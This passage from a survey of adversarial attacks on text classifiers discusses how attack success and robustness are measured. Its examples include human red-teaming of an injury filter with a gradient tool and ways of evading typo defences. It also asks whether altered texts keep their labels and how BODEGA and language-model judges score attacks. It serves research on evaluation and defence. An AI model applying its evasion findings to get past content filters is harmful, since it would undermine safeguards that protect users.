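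Computation also provides a common scale for attack and defence. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models to resist attacks on a spam task, using an extra 0.001% of the original training computation. Before this extra training, an attack that used a millionth of the original training computation on each text succeeded about half the time. Afterwards, an attack using the same amount succeeded on under 10% of texts. The extra training took only as much computation as attacking ten texts at that strength, and the defender has to do it only once.

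The longer trend was less favourable to the defender. For each model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, every line had a slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5, doubling the adversarial training means the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much computation. If both sides double their computation, the attacker gains. Larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage if that continues. Their suggestion extrapolates from models of up to 12 billion parameters and assumes that attackers don't find a more efficient search.

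Some adversaries are people, whose effort is most naturally measured in time. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They paid contractors to write injurious continuations that the classifier would accept. The contractors could write whatever they liked, so there was no perturbation set, and other people confirmed that each text described an injury. Some contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words using the model's gradients and ranked replacements by how much they lowered the score.

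| Average time to find one failure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training doubled the time in both conditions. The estimate of 44 minutes is rough, with a 95% interval from 31 to 67 minutes. On ordinary test texts, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations before and after the training, so a test without an adversary would have shown no improvement.

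At these rates, someone using the tool for eight hours would find about 37 failures in the original classifier and 18 in the improved one. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a filter that never fails in use, and for that purpose 18 failures are hardly better than 37. For a platform that wants to discourage casual abuse, twice the work per failure might be enough. Human time is harder to reproduce than a query count, though, because it depends on the people, their practice and their tools. The tool alone shortened the search by 35% to 41%, nearly enough to cancel the benefit of the training. A contractor needed 26 minutes to find a failure in the improved classifier with the tool, compared with 20 minutes in the original without it.

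## Whether the altered texts still deserve their original label

The formula for robust accuracy assumes that every member of S(x) has the same correct label as x. If an attack changes "a good film" to "a bad film" and the classifier switches from positive to negative, the classifier is right, but its answer counts as an error. Invalid texts like this one, whose correct label has changed, make measured accuracy too low, whereas a weak search makes it too high.

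In the ten-text example, the attack found errors on five texts and left accuracy at 40%. If two of the five altered texts no longer deserve their original label, only three of those errors are valid, and accuracy is 60%. This corrected figure is an upper bound, because a longer search might have found valid errors on the other two texts. The uncorrected 40% is not a bound, because accuracy over the valid texts could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

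### How invalid texts get into the set

Word vectors place two words close together if they occur in similar contexts, as "good" and "bad" do, so a plain nearest-neighbour search can offer one as a substitute for the other. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, in which synonyms are moved closer together and antonyms further apart, but it accepts any pair with a similarity of at least 0.5. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

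A simple thesaurus lookup returns synonyms for every sense of a word. "Cold" is a synonym of "cool", but replacing "cool" with "cold" in "a cool comedy" removes the praise. BAE masks a word and takes its substitutes from a language model's predictions for the gap. This keeps the sentence fluent but can change its meaning, since "bad" fits the gap in "a ___ film" as well as "good" does. BERT-Attack leaves the original word in place while a language model suggests substitutes, but these can also differ in meaning.

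Many attacks use a sentence encoder to turn the original and altered texts into vectors, and reject the altered text if the similarity is below a threshold. But changing one word moves the vector of a long review very little, even if that word states the reviewer's verdict. A limit on edit distance doesn't account for meaning at all. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) includes an attack on a fact-checking classifier that made a true claim false by editing one character, which changed the year of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987.

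An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but could change its correct label.

### The same search on different sets

The gap between sources of substitutes that Yoo and colleagues found on Yelp also appears on short film reviews (MR) and natural language inference (SNLI). The table gives the success rates of their greedy search against BERT.

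| Dataset | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| MR | 20.6% | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| SNLI | 19.8% | 49.6% | 87.3% |

On Yelp, the weakest search with HowNet substitutes, which attacked words in random order, succeeded on 72.3% of reviews, while the strongest search with word-vector substitutes succeeded on 47.2%. Yoo and colleagues point out that allowing a larger set of substitutes loosens the definition of a valid adversarial example.

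Morris and colleagues used the same approach to find out why TextFooler had higher reported success rates than an earlier genetic attack. TextFooler also had looser constraints, so they ran both searches on MR under both its constraints and much stricter ones. Under TextFooler's constraints, its greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of texts and the genetic search on 95.0%. Under the stricter constraints, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. Switching the search changed the success rate by at most four percentage points, while switching the constraints changed it by more than 80. The genetic search was slightly better both times, so TextFooler's advantage had come from its constraints.

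### What human readers say about the altered texts

To choose the stricter constraints, Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes to a text preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They avoided asking whether two texts were "similar", because readers may say yes when only a few words differ. Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28 and those altered by the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

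"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity to 0.9 and its minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. Average human ratings of how well the altered texts preserved meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three datasets, but the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. The paper concludes that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Some valid adversarial examples still met the stricter requirements. For example, BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films".

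Strict thresholds also discard valid texts, so these low success rates may overstate robustness. The ratings measure meaning, but the metric requires only that the label stay the same, and a review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly negative.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine word-based attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews and surveyed 378 people about the altered texts. Each participant first labelled five altered and five unaltered texts as positive or negative. The texts had at most 50 words, and no participant saw two versions of the same one. Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones.

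| Attack | Source of substitutes | Readers gave the original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Language model | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| Fast genetic | Word vectors | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | Word vectors | 85.9% | 2.47 |
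| Kuleshov | Word vectors | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| Improved genetic | Word vectors | 87.5% | 2.58 |

Texts altered by the four attacks that use word vectors did not differ significantly from the unaltered texts, but those altered by the other five did. HowNet and WordNet also gave Yoo and colleagues higher success rates than word vectors did, so some of those extra successes were probably not classifier errors. However, Yoo and colleagues applied other filters, so the shares of invalid texts may differ.

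Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. That overstates the effect of the attacks, because readers also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the unaltered texts. The drop is 17 points. If readers are equally reliable on altered texts and each invalid text has simply swapped its label, the invalid share q satisfies

88.78% − 77.56% × q = 71.86%,

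which gives about 22%. If the invalid texts had instead become so muddled that readers guessed, the share would be about 44%.

The number of altered words had no significant effect on whether readers gave the original label. Limiting that number therefore does not ensure that a text keeps its label, since changing one word can reverse a review. Automatic similarity scores are not a reliable guide either. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked BERT on SST-2, the altered sentences had an average similarity to the originals of 0.83 for BAE and 0.82 for TextFooler. In the survey, which used other review datasets, the two attacks differed by 30 points in how often readers gave the original label.

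*TextGrad* (Hou et al., 2023) reports an even lower figure for its gradient-based attack, although the attack allows substitutions only within certain parts of speech and uses WordNet to remove antonyms. Four annotators labeled the altered versions of 100 SST-2 sentences on which both TextGrad and BAE had fooled a classifier. On average, they gave the original label to 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.75% of BAE's. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite the remaining 56.5% as the share of TextGrad's attacks that change a sentence's meaning, but the annotators judged only sentiment.

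Because there are only two possible labels, these results mean people agreed with the classifier's new answer more often than with the original one. The sample is small and has no unaltered sentences for comparison, and sentences on which two attacks both succeed may be unusually ambiguous. Still, the effect on measured accuracy could be large. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 93.14% to 6.04% under TextGrad. If only 43.5% of TextGrad's successes were valid, the accuracy would be about 55%.

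Invalid texts can also harm a model during adversarial training, which teaches it to give them their original labels. When Hou and colleagues trained BERT on TextGrad's texts, its clean accuracy fell to 80.40%, possibly in part because of wrong labels. Morris and colleagues found that adding 7,382 TextFooler examples to the training data lowered clean accuracy, while adding 825 examples from the stricter attack raised it slightly. Neither addition made the model significantly more robust.

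### Sets that are too narrow

A set that contains only valid texts can still give a misleading result if it leaves out changes a real attacker would make. Abad Rocamora and colleagues showed this with two defences against typos. One, by Pruthi and colleagues, corrects misspelled words before classification. The other, by Jones and colleagues, groups words that typos could turn into one another and gives the classifier the same code for every word in a group.

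The developers of both defences had tested them against attacks that followed five rules. An attack could not change a word twice, change a word's first or last character, or change a word of fewer than four characters, and it could use only lowercase English letters. The rules are meant to keep every word readable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that an attacker can make a word unreadable as long as the sentence keeps its overall meaning, and that real attackers also insert and delete spaces.

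They ran their Charmer attack on SST-2 under all five rules, then dropped one rule at a time. The table gives attack success rates.

| Rule dropped | Against Pruthi and colleagues' defence | Against Jones and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| No word changed twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| No short words | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Last character fixed | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| First character fixed | 98.58% | 88.93% |
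| Lowercase English letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The classifier with Jones and colleagues' defence had a clean accuracy of 83.94%. With all the rules in place, the defence worked as designed, and accuracy under attack was about 83%. Relaxing the rules slightly, so that Charmer could use spaces, punctuation and other characters, reduced it to under 2%.

These misspellings probably changed few labels. Without the rules, Charmer needed an average of only 1.28 edits against Pruthi and colleagues' defence. Crowd workers also labelled HotFlip's misspelled news items almost as accurately as clean ones. But readers can easily spot misspellings, which would matter to an attacker who wants a text to look ordinary.

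### Scoring the change instead of limiting it

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion object to fixed similarity thresholds because nobody has an easy way to choose one that guarantees the label stays valid. Their benchmark, BODEGA, covers four tasks: detecting hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. It accepts any altered text that changes the classifier's decision and scores how well the attack preserved the original:

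BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score.

Confusion is 1 if the attack changed the classifier's decision and 0 if it did not. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings of how similar two sentences are. The character score is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. A successful attack with a semantic score of 0.75 that changed four characters in 100 would score 1 × 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72. The benchmark averages the scores over all attacked texts. It sets no query limit, because limits vary so much between services, but it reports the average number of queries.

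A combined score can hide which part of an attack failed. The table shows two attacks on hyperpartisan news classifiers, averaged over four models.

| Attack | BODEGA score | Decisions changed | Semantic score | Character score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 0.36 | 60% | 0.61 | 0.97 | 589 |
| PWWS | 0.37 | 79% | 0.48 | 0.98 | 2,052 |

PWWS changed more decisions, while BAE preserved more of the meaning with less than a third of the queries. Their scores are similar, which hides these differences. The benchmark reports the parts of the score separately too, so this is a problem only when a later comparison leaves them out. The score also can't be converted into accuracy, because it counts a successful text with a semantic score of 0.48 as roughly half an error, although whether the text still deserves its label is a yes-or-no question.

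Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion checked 80 altered texts by hand. These were the 20 highest-scoring texts for each task from BERT-Attack's attacks on a small recurrent network. They judged that 82.5% had kept their original meaning. The meaning had changed in a major way in none of the propaganda texts, one news article, five fact-checking texts and eight rumours. Since these were the best-scoring texts, the proportion of invalid ones among all successful attacks is probably higher.

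Rizzo, Lo Cascio and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic Quality Assessment of Textual Adversarial Examples*, also use a threshold, but apply it to five measures of quality together. Each measure has an ideal value of 1, and an altered text passes if its total shortfall across all five is below a limit. A sum lets high values on some measures make up for a low value on another, although Rizzo and colleagues say their method prevents this. With a limit of 1, a text that scores 0.1 on one measure and 1 on the rest passes with a shortfall of 0.9, while a text that scores 0.75 on all five fails with 1.25. The method had little effect on success rates, which rose from 64.3% to 67.1% for a genetic attack and fell from 48.3% to 43.4% for particle swarm. Rizzo and colleagues did not check the altered texts with human readers.

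### Language models as judges

Researchers have recently begun using language models to judge whether an altered text means the same as the original. The measured agreement with people comes from attacks that try to make chatbots give false answers, so it may not carry over to text classifiers. Both studies below use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

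A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *SECA* (2025), a language model agreed with one annotator on 86.5% of judgements and with another on 80.8%, for kappas of 0.735 and 0.629. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a small Gemini model with two annotators on 150 examples and found kappas of 0.680 and 0.639. The kappa between the two annotators was 0.634, so the model agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

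Kappa does not show which way a judge errs. If the judge accepts invalid texts, measured accuracy will be too low, and if it rejects valid ones, accuracy will be too high. Wrong acceptances can build up when the judge is part of the search. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of invalid texts, and an attack finds 20 invalid texts that change the classifier's answer. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An evaluator should therefore measure the judge's reliability on the texts that the attack finally returns.

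Asking the judge to label the altered text would be more direct than asking it to compare the text's meaning with the original's. But the judge would then be a text classifier too, and might make the same mistakes as the one being tested.

### Who should choose the set

The defender often chooses the set of allowed alterations, especially for certificates. Fixing the set in advance makes the claim clear and lets others check it, but a defence can do very well on a set that matches its design and fail just outside it, as with the typo rules.

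Morris and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues both think the constraints should depend on the attacker's situation. A student who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs it to be grammatical. People who download a pirated document may not mind obvious alterations as long as they can read it. A phishing email fails if it looks strange. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts, compared with 21% of the unaltered ones. A classifier can still be wrong about a strange-looking text, even if no phisher would send it. Letting researchers who design attacks choose the constraints is riskier, since looser constraints make their attacks look stronger.

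Whether an altered text keeps its label also depends on the task. One attack in BODEGA changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" in a long news article. That makes the article less accurate, but the classifier was meant to recognise hyperpartisan writing, so the label still holds. In a fact-checking test, the same substitution could turn a true claim into a false one. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion say that adapting their score to each type of text would require a study with human annotators.

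The task is the best basis for the outer limit on allowed changes, because a classifier is not wrong to drop the original label when a change has made that label incorrect. Within that limit, the attacker's purpose can determine which changes are worth testing. No automatic filter enforces the limit reliably, so an evaluator also needs people to label a sample of the altered texts that fooled the classifier, mixed with unaltered ones as in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey.
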